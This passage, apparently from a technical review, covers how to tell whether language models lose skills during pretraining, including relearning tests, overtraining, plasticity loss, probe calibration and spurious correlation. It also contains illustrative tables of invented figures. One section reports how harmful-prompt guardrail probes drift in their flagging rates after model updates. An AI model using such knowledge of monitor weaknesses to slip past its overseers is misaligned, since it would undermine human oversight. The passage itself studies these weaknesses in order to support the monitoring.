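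The evidence that the models had lost German in the meantime is weaker. Plantinga and colleagues tested this by connecting the changing encoder, which processes the sound, to the original German decoder, which writes the words. Accuracy fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as with shuffled audio. But the original decoder works like a frozen probe, so it could have failed because the encoder's format had changed.

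### What the faster relearning is specific to

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it still holds some trace of the fact, or merely because the names and phrasing are familiar. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these explanations with 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact, some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned it, some saw the name and the answer but never together, and some learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 other facts, which caused partial forgetting, before reteaching the original facts.

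Early in reteaching, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 nats more for learned facts than for facts whose parts the model had only seen separately. Copies of the model that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage (−0.002 nats), so practice at answering the question was probably not the cause. However, having learned a wrong answer can interfere with learning the right one, which could have hidden a small benefit from practice.

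The effect was modest. Previously learned facts reached a probability of 0.9 in about 0.69 fewer steps than entirely new facts, which took roughly four, a reduction of 18 per cent. Part of this is a head start, since the model still slightly favoured the right answers when reteaching began. The 0.177-nat figure excludes the head start because Zhou subtracted each fact's starting level. It also stayed almost constant while forgetting, as measured by the direct test, deepened and then partly reversed, so a low score on a direct test is a poor guide to how much savings remain.

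Even well-controlled savings are only indirect evidence of retained structure. They show that past training changed how the weights respond to new training, but not where the change is or whether the model could use it unaided. Zhou identifies no storage mechanism, and the result comes from one model with three random seeds.

The hardest part of testing whether a faded skill is gone is finding a comparison model that never had it. Training one on a corpus without the skill would be ideal but expensive. A checkpoint from before the skill appeared is cheaper, but it has also had less training of every other kind. Teaching the earlier and later checkpoints a made-up rule of similar difficulty gives an estimate of how much that difference in training affects learning.

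| Steps to reach 80% on held-out items (invented figures) | Checkpoint before the skill appeared | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The faded skill | 200 | 120 |
| A made-up rule, new to both | 200 | 150 |

The late checkpoint learns the faded skill in 40 per cent fewer steps (120 instead of 200), but it also learns the made-up rule in 25 per cent fewer. If general improvement were the only cause, the faded skill would have taken about 150 steps. It took 120, which is 20 per cent fewer.

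### When fine-tuning teaches the skill

A high score after fine-tuning does not show that the model had the skill beforehand. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing between bringing out an existing skill and teaching a new one.

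In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines connecting pairs of cities, a task absent from pretraining. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

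The median model scored 0.89 on held-out questions of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, but scores on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. None of the models had practised the task before, so the 0.89 came from new learning, and held-out items alone would not have shown how narrow that learning was. A relearning test therefore needs items that differ in kind from the fine-tuning data.

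Yang and Park also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's internal representation of the cities. Scores on the familiar kind of question then varied more widely, from 0.10 to 0.86, and correlated more strongly with scores on the mixed questions (r = 0.67, up from 0.51). Models with an unsuitable representation could no longer rebuild it to fit the training data. A similar penalty might help distinguish recovery from new learning in a language model, although a skill stored in an unusual form could fail this test too.

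Direct tests had shown little sign of these differences. Yang and Park took two models that generalised badly and trained them to imitate the outputs of one that generalised well. Their agreement with it on next tokens rose from 81 per cent to 83 or 84 per cent, but their scores on mixed questions after fine-tuning stayed near 0.07. Training them to copy the better model's internal representation instead of its outputs raised the scores to 0.28 and 0.27.

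### Catastrophic overtraining

A model can also become harder to fine-tune as pretraining continues. The best-known evidence is in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues. They took OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and instruction-tuned each one with the learning rate that worked best for it. The base model had kept improving, but after instruction tuning the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion.

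Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, 125 times the compute-optimal amount. They did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to three trillion tokens, only about 21 times the compute-optimal amount for that size.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the decline in performance after fine-tuning to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage later in pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. For a fixed amount of noise, the damage to the model's predictions grew with every increase in pretraining. The damage eventually grew faster than the base model improved, so beyond some point more pretraining made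 the noisy model worse.

Their analysis of a two-layer linear network explains how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ_n lowers the loss by σ_n². But if the network has width d and each weight then receives noise with variance γ², the new feature also adds about 2dγ²σ_n to the expected loss. The net change is

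(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n.

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss of the noisy network by 3, while a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Each feature adds places where noise can do harm, and late features are too weak to make up for that harm.

Fine-tuning is less random than added noise, but with a fixed learning rate it followed the same pattern. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each of the 30-million-parameter models, long pretraining eventually worsened predictions on general web text for four of six fine-tuning tasks, and on the fine-tuning task itself for two. A lower learning rate limited the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

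A late checkpoint can score badly after fine-tuning because the fine-tuning damaged an ability that was intact before. Researchers should therefore report the direct score from before fine-tuning beside the later scores.

### Is the number of tokens to blame?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as training data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights move. For a loss of ½λx², where λ is the sharpness, a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, so training is stable only if λ is below 2/η. As η falls, the weights can settle in sharper regions, where the larger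 steps of fine-tuning do more damage.

The timing of changes during training supports Rofin and colleagues' account. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B both trained at a constant learning rate for most of their runs and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and their forgetting experiments used only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

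The small models in the earlier study complicate this account, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of them and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Differences in the final learning rate cannot explain that growth. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of those extra steps. Until an experiment separates them, a relearning test should not compare a checkpoint from the constant-learning-rate phase with one from after the decay.

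The fine-tuning method matters as well. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual change of training objective:

J = (1 − α) J_pretraining + α J_fine-tuning.

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the early part of fine-tuning. Performance again declined with longer pretraining when the switch was abrupt, as is usual, but it held steady or improved when the switch was gradual or pretraining text was mixed in throughout. On one of the two instruction datasets, the final checkpoint gave the best result. The late checkpoint could evidently still become a good assistant. However, this remedy is poorly suited to a relearning test, because the added pretraining text may contain examples of the skill being tested.

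### Plasticity loss

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for this in eight GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models trained on five billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded the area under its loss curve, and discarded the copy. They call this behavioural test of learning speed a probing task.

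At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5 per cent in the largest. Every model eventually started to get worse. The smallest two did so straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The onset roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T counts blocks of five billion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times the parameters can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before its plasticity starts to decline.

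The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and at about nine trillion for one with seven billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this is consistent with the OLMo results. But the second figure is an extrapolation to a model 22 times the size of the largest they trained, and the effects were so small that they had to smooth the curves to locate the onset. They also found the decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it does not require abrupt changes of language.

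The learning rate in these runs was constant except during a warm-up at the start of each language, so the decay that Rofin and colleagues blame for overtraining cannot explain this decline. The two groups may be describing different problems. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as *more* plastic, meaning that they learn new features and overwrite old ones more quickly. OLMo-1B's results fit either description, because it got worse both at following instructions, which was the new task, and on general benchmarks.

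The researchers tracked the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive neurons, and how widely attention heads spread their attention, but none of these explained the loss of plasticity. Each accompanied the decline in some models and not in others. In a relearning test, slow relearning in a late checkpoint may therefore have nothing to do with the faded skill, which is another reason to teach the checkpoint a made-up rule for comparison.

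### Short fine-tuning of successive checkpoints

Model developers already use a simple version of the method. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on 4.19 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 600 billion mid-training tokens with more reasoning and instruction data. At several points, the team briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same examples and ran the same tests each time.

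| Score after short fine-tuning | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 35.8 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3 | 73.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.6 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.2 | 72.6 |

The team fine-tuned the final copy for three passes over the examples and the earlier copies for only two, so it presents the scores as diagnostic evidence rather than a strictly matched comparison. The extra pass probably doesn't account for gains of 28 to 43 points, but it could affect small differences between late checkpoints. The scores also don't show whether the gains come from better elicitation or new learning, because mid-training included instructions and worked reasoning.

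Fine-tuning was meant to bring out the model's knowledge, but the model scored lower on one benchmark, MMLU, afterwards. Without fine-tuning, the last five checkpoints of general pretraining averaged 59.5, 15 points more than the fine-tuned copy. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the test without fine-tuning used a subset of 1,425 questions and its format may have differed. If the gap is real, fine-tuning hid or damaged some of the model's knowledge.

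The choice of fine-tuning examples can have a similar effect. When the team fine-tuned one checkpoint on three differently filtered versions of the same data, it scored 73.8, 65.0 and 67.6 on HumanEval+. The version that produced the lowest programming score also produced the highest mathematics score. A nine-point difference between two checkpoints could therefore arise because the fine-tuning recipe suits one of them better.

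Before using the recipe to judge a late checkpoint, the researcher should test it on an earlier checkpoint that still has the skill, where the score should not fall. Trying several learning rates on every checkpoint, and choosing among them with items kept out of the final test, makes it less likely that one checkpoint fails only because the settings suit another. Neighbouring checkpoints should go through the same procedure, since Wen and colleagues found that checkpoints from the same run can generalise differently after identical training.

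## When does a probe reading predict behaviour?

Running capability controls and relearning tests at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, while running a fitted probe takes almost none. If the probe signal reliably predicted behaviour, a developer could probe every checkpoint and run the other tests only on suspicious ones. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to calibrate the probe by measuring how much behaviour changes with a given change in the signal, and how large the prediction error is.

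### How to calibrate a probe

The researcher first measures the probe signal x and the held-out accuracy y at many checkpoints of one training run. Using the earlier checkpoints, the researcher fits a relation between the changes in the two, such as

Δy = a + bΔx,

where b is the number of accuracy points that go with one unit of probe signal. The researcher then fixes a and b, predicts the change in accuracy at each later checkpoint, and compares the predictions with the measured changes. The split between fitting and testing should follow the order of training. Neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that a random split would test the relation on near copies of the checkpoints used to fit it.

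Reports should compare the probe's prediction error with the errors of two rules that ignore the probe, one that predicts no change in accuracy and one that predicts the average change so far. A small error alone doesn't show that the probe is useful. If accuracy rarely moves by more than one percentage point between checkpoints, always predicting "no change" would do as well as a probe whose predictions are within one point on average.

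The next step is to apply the same a and b to runs with other random seeds, and then to other models, since a relation found in one run can result from that run's learning-rate schedule or data order. The PolyPythias runs of van der Wal and colleagues would suit the test on other seeds because they already have probe scores throughout training, but they would need behavioural tests that match the probed properties.

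The data must also include declines, because a relation fitted while both measures were rising may not hold when one falls. If the run contains no decline, the researcher can produce one by editing the training text, as Li and Sreedhar did with "a" and "an".

Finally, the probe signal has to vary for a researcher to estimate b. The accuracy of Wilam's Python probes stayed at its ceiling once training had begun, so Δx would be close to zero throughout. A researcher could calibrate only a measure that still varied, such as the margin.

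### Why unrelated series correlate

Correlating the probe signal with accuracy across checkpoints can be misleading, because two series that both drift over time often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. The statistician Udny Yule demonstrated this in 1926 and called it "nonsense correlation".

His clearest case was the random walk, a series that changes by an independent random amount at each step. These changes accumulate, so the series tends to wander away from its starting point. Two independent walks will have a strong positive correlation if they happen to wander in the same direction, or a strong negative one if they wander in opposite directions. In 2017, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the correlation between two long independent walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. With 100 independent pairs of observations, it would be 0.1. Recording more steps doesn't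 reduce this spread, because the walks keep wandering. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) therefore warns against using the correlation to test whether two such series are independent.

Other measures of correlation have the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) analyses distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relations, and cites a simulation in which 1,000 pairs of independent walks produced substantial distance correlations. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) covers measures that use only the order of the values.

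Training curves can behave much like random walks. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that curves from Atari runs were better described as accumulated shocks than as fluctuations around a fixed trend. Subtracting each value from the next removed most of the dependence on time. Pretraining may differ in detail, but many of its measures also drift in one direction for long stretches, which makes the problem worse.

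A result from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows that a strong correlation can mean little. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of a middle-layer probe and the gap in accuracy between the best layer and the final layer both rose at each of seven successive checkpoints, so each had a rank correlation of 1.000 with training step. Either measure would have the same rank correlation with any other quantity that rose at every checkpoint, such as the run's cumulative electricity use.

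The p-value of 0.0004 for the probe's rise is the probability that seven values in random order would rise at every step or fall at every step. But successive checkpoints are not in random order. If each value were equally likely to be higher or lower than the one before, the probability would be 2/2⁶, or about 3 per cent.

### Comparing changes

In this invented example, a model's accuracy and the margins of two probes all fall over seven checkpoints. Comparing changes between checkpoints removes most of the shared drift.

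| Checkpoint (invented figures) | Held-out accuracy, % | Margin of probe A | Margin of probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 89 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 86 | 96 | 93 |
| 4 | 85 | 92 | 92 |
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| 6 | 81 | 85 | 86 |
| 7 | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Correlation with accuracy, levels | | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with accuracy, changes | | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Probe B follows the individual changes in accuracy more closely than probe A, although both margins fall from 100 to 82 and both seem to track accuracy almost perfectly overall. Accuracy falls alternately by one point and by three, and only probe B's margin tends to fall further when accuracy does. The best-fitting rule for probe B is that accuracy falls by two thirds of a point for each unit of margin lost. This rule misses the actual change by a third of a point on average, whereas always predicting the average fall of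 two points misses by a full point. Probe A does no better than that constant prediction. Six changes are far too few for a real calibration, and these errors were measured on the same data used to fit the rule, so a proper test would use the next checkpoints.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this comparison with real data in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, in 90 runs total. In each run, they tracked the gap between training and validation accuracy and measured how much individual training examples differed in how they changed the weights. This measure uses no classifier, but it raises the same statistical question.

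| How they compared the two series | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| After removing a linear trend | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

The link between probe readings and behaviour remained after every correction, but it was much weaker than it appeared from the correlation in levels. Each run, rather than each checkpoint, was also treated as one independent observation, so that a hundred similar checkpoints would not count as a hundred pieces of evidence.

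Comparing changes between checkpoints can hide a real link between probe scores and behaviour. Subtracting one noisy score from another increases the noise, so the link can look weak if the checkpoints are close together. If the probe score changes several checkpoints before behaviour does, the two will also show little correlation over matching intervals. Researchers should try several interval lengths and delays, and choose among them using only the checkpoints reserved for fitting. A drop in the learning rate could also change both measures in the same interval without any direct link between them, which is another reason to test the relation on runs with a different schedule.

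### Probes trained on the model's own success

Most of the probes discussed so far learn a concept. Their labels, such as "true" or "past tense", depend only on the text and are the same at every checkpoint. A probe can instead learn to predict the model's behaviour, with each question labelled by whether the model answers it correctly. We then don't have to assume that the model uses a particular concept.

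*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* tests this approach on checkpoints of OLMo3-7B. For each question from six benchmarks in maths, code, reasoning and general knowledge, the researchers sampled eight answers and recorded the share that were correct. The probe predicted this share from the model's activations on the question, before the model wrote anything. At step 800,000, a linear probe reached an average AUROC of only 0.58, while the best design, a small transformer that receives activations from every layer, reached 0.79. The transformer probe cut the time for a full evaluation from 47 minutes to three.

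This is also the design that kept an AUROC of about 0.75 through to the final checkpoint. But a steady AUROC doesn't show that the probe can detect a loss of ability. A probe that had only learned which questions are hard could rank them well at every checkpoint, even if the model's overall accuracy halved. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question would show how much of the 0.75 comes from difficulty alone. A better test would be to predict which questions the model starts or stops answering correctly between two checkpoints.

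In an experiment directly relevant to declining probe readings, the researchers damaged the checkpoint from step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 or 20 per cent of the weights' typical size.

| Checkpoint | Measured success | Predicted success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| 10 per cent noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
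| 20 per cent noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

With the stronger noise, the model's accuracy fell by 20.5 points, but the probe predicted a drop of only 6.0. The AUROC fell by less than 0.03, which was too little to indicate a problem this large.

The probe underestimated both falls by a similar factor, predicting 31 per cent of the smaller one and 29 per cent of the larger. A correction calculated from the smaller fall would have given a predicted loss of 19.2 points for the larger one, which is close to the true figure. So the change in the probe's signal may still have been informative, even though its raw prediction was badly wrong. Two damaged checkpoints are not enough to establish that, and a probe corrected for noise spread over all the weights could easily misjudge the damage from a habit that displaces one rule.

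### Readings at a fixed threshold

Many probes work as alarms whose threshold stays fixed as the model changes. To test such alarms, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later release or a version from a later stage of post-training, and kept the probe and threshold unchanged.

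Across 18 comparisons, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

| Update | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917 to 0.911 | from 1.01% to 15.12% | from 40% to 79% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 0.916 to 0.916 | about three times as many | from 42% to 57% |
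| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | about 95% fewer | from 74% to 37% |

A uniform shift in the scores is enough to produce the first row. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.917. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts and 36 per cent of harmful ones. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15 and 82 per cent. The AUROC stays at 0.917 because the prompts are still ranked in the same order.

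In the last row, the probe could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost as well as before, although the share of harmful prompts above the threshold had halved. Someone who tracked only that share might mistake this for a fading signal and conclude that the model had become much worse at recognising harm.

Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the average and spread of scores on harmless inputs. A model using only those two quantities predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 preregistered cases, and in 77.3 per cent of the 22 cases where the rate had really moved. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a shift but cannot forecast one.

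Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts requires no new labels, and it brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases in the first half of the study. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, in which the ranking of prompts again survived post-training while the threshold drifted. In that study, resetting the threshold worked only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones.

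These updates mostly involve post-training, and the two Llama base models are the closest case to continued pretraining. The results also concern the probe's error rates, not what the models would do with a harmful request. When calibrating a probe, researchers should decide in advance whether it should predict a ranking, an average or the share of items above a threshold, because a relation that holds for one can fail for another.

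### Probes often move first on the way up

A probe would be especially useful if its signal changed before behaviour did, and there is good evidence that this happens when models are learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as addition and reversing a sequence, and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before reversal counted as learned, the largest model tested with probes could not reverse any five-token sequences, but a linear probe predicted 77 per cent of the individual tokens.

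Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored on one token at a time. If each of five tokens has an independent 77 per cent chance of being right, all five are right only 27 per cent of the time. The model got no answers right, so scoring probably does not explain the probe's whole lead. On some easier tasks, a probe could do well even on an untrained model, so a high score there does not show that the model had begun to learn.

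In large language models, a probe can detect a signal long before the model's behaviour reflects it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* adds an artificial signal to one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asks the model which sentence changed.

| Training so far | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
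| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Between the last two rows, the model's accuracy rose by 78.5 points and the probe's by 0.8. The probe detected the information early, but its accuracy was almost no help in predicting when the model would start to report it. The researchers chose this setting after looking at many others. In the released model, moving the artificial signal from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

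He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, offer one explanation for such leads. The model computes a token's score as h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's row in the output matrix. Training changes both, so between two checkpoints the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

Early in training, h may already separate two answers along a direction that their rows in the output matrix do not yet pick up. A probe learns its own direction from labels, so it can detect the difference sooner. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model was still choosing between the two forms at chance.

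To test this explanation, He and colleagues trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 at the slowest rate and by step 1,024 at the other two. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, and the task was to predict how common the next token would be. Even so, if an ordinary training setting can change how long the probe leads the output, a delay measured in one model may not apply to another.

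### Why the lead may reverse on the way down

A probe reading that changes before an ability does during learning will not necessarily change first when the ability is lost. Suppose a model can do a task only while its activations contain the relevant information and its later layers use it. The ability appears once both conditions hold, so the information is present at least as early as the ability. The ability ends when either condition fails, so the model can lose the ability while the information remains, but it cannot keep the ability after the information is gone. A probe for that information can therefore rise before the ability appears, yet fall only after the ability is lost, or not fall at all.

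The explanation from He and colleagues doesn't apply to declines either. They found that the mismatch between activations and output matrix was largest early in training. Once the output matrix had settled, each checkpoint's activations worked best with its own output matrix or a neighbouring checkpoint's. The main source of the early lead is therefore gone by late pretraining.

A graded measure such as the margin between two classes might still give a warning, because it can shrink for many checkpoints before any answer changes. But in OpenCoder the margin fell for most Python constructs while behaviour mostly held steady, so an alarm based on it would often be false. Calibrating the alarm would require measuring how far the margin can fall before answers start to change, and how often it falls that far without any loss.

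There is little direct evidence on the order of events in a decline. In Li and Sreedhar's web runs, the probe for a name's gender was not useful as a warning because most of its signal had faded before the model learned the pronoun rule.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to test whether a signal can detect a decline is to apply it where a decline is known to have happened. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) checked its measuring method this way before drawing conclusions from it. The check used six pairs of training histories that differed only in whether the researchers had re-initialised something during training. The method separated the histories in each pair by 14 to 38 times the variation between repeated measurements. If it had failed to separate them, a later finding of "no difference" would have meant very little.

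*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) describes a more elaborate test, which used small image encoders, not language models. A program generated each image from three known numbers, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its overall intensity. Kakati used LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two versions of the same pattern. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted linear readouts to predict the three numbers from the encoder's activations, and called their average R² "readability".

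In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never regained its peak. The training loss and RankMe, a version of effective rank, continued to improve throughout. At every checkpoint after the fall began, eight of 11 signals that need no labels had better values in the runs that had declined than in those that hadn't.

Kakati also tried three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. The best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start. The checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always came after the decline had begun. Readability at these checkpoints was down by a median of 0.21, no better than at the last checkpoint.

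Effective rank measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions, not what those directions encode. Almost all the declines involved the same combination of the three numbers, while other combinations stayed readable. So an encoder can lose one combination and still spread its activations more evenly than before.

The result should not be applied directly to language models. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of an image, showed no decline when trained on the same images. The LeJEPA decline also disappeared when the two versions of each pattern had slightly different shapes. The experiment used readability as the ground truth, so it tested whether other signals could replace a probe, not whether a probe predicts behaviour.

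A corresponding test for a language model would need a known change in the model's behaviour. Li and Sreedhar's edited versions of TinyStories would be a good starting point. Researchers could train a model on the normal text until it learned to choose between "a" and "an", switch to the edited text, and record whether the probe signal fell before, with or after the model's accuracy. Repeating this with different doses of edited text would also show whether larger falls in the signal went with larger falls in accuracy.

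### Effective rank and performance

Kakati's result concerns one training method, but results from language models also cast doubt on using effective rank in place of behavioural tests. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports that RankMe fell and recovered before the model learned each of the hard tasks tested. On a logical-deduction task, this happened about 49,000 steps before Pythia-2.8B began to succeed. This lead is weak evidence that RankMe predicts the ability, because a collapse at the start of every run will precede almost any ability that appears later. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, and the same early collapse occurred on all seven of the easier benchmarks.

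On the same task, RankMe in the smaller Pythia-410M followed much the same course as in the larger model. It reached a low point at step 32, recovered by step 1,000 and then declined gradually. Yet the smaller model later lost most of its accuracy, while the larger model's accuracy rose to 50 per cent. In the small transformers, RankMe at its low point distinguished easy tasks from hard ones 93 per cent of the time, but among tasks of similar difficulty it was no better than chance at predicting which the model would learn first.

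The largest controlled comparison comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, varying the batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They compared each model's performance with the effective rank of its output matrix. Models with a higher rank tended to have a lower loss, but with many exceptions. The rank varied by a factor of two among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and by a factor of eight among the smallest models with a loss near 6.5.

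The training settings explain many of the exceptions. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered it without consistently harming performance. Effective rank and performance can therefore correlate across models because the same settings affect both. Two other geometric measures and the geometry of the final-layer activations predicted performance no better.

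Kulkarni and colleagues also examined saturation, the late decline in small Pythia models that earlier work had linked to low rank. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training, just as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. They trained an OLMo model with nearly the same configuration, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, the rank fell much lower but the loss still did not rise. Low rank alone was therefore not enough to cause the decline. A sudden drop in rank may still be a useful warning, because the Pythia drop was abrupt and the harmless OLMo one was gradual, but one example of each is not enough to set a threshold.
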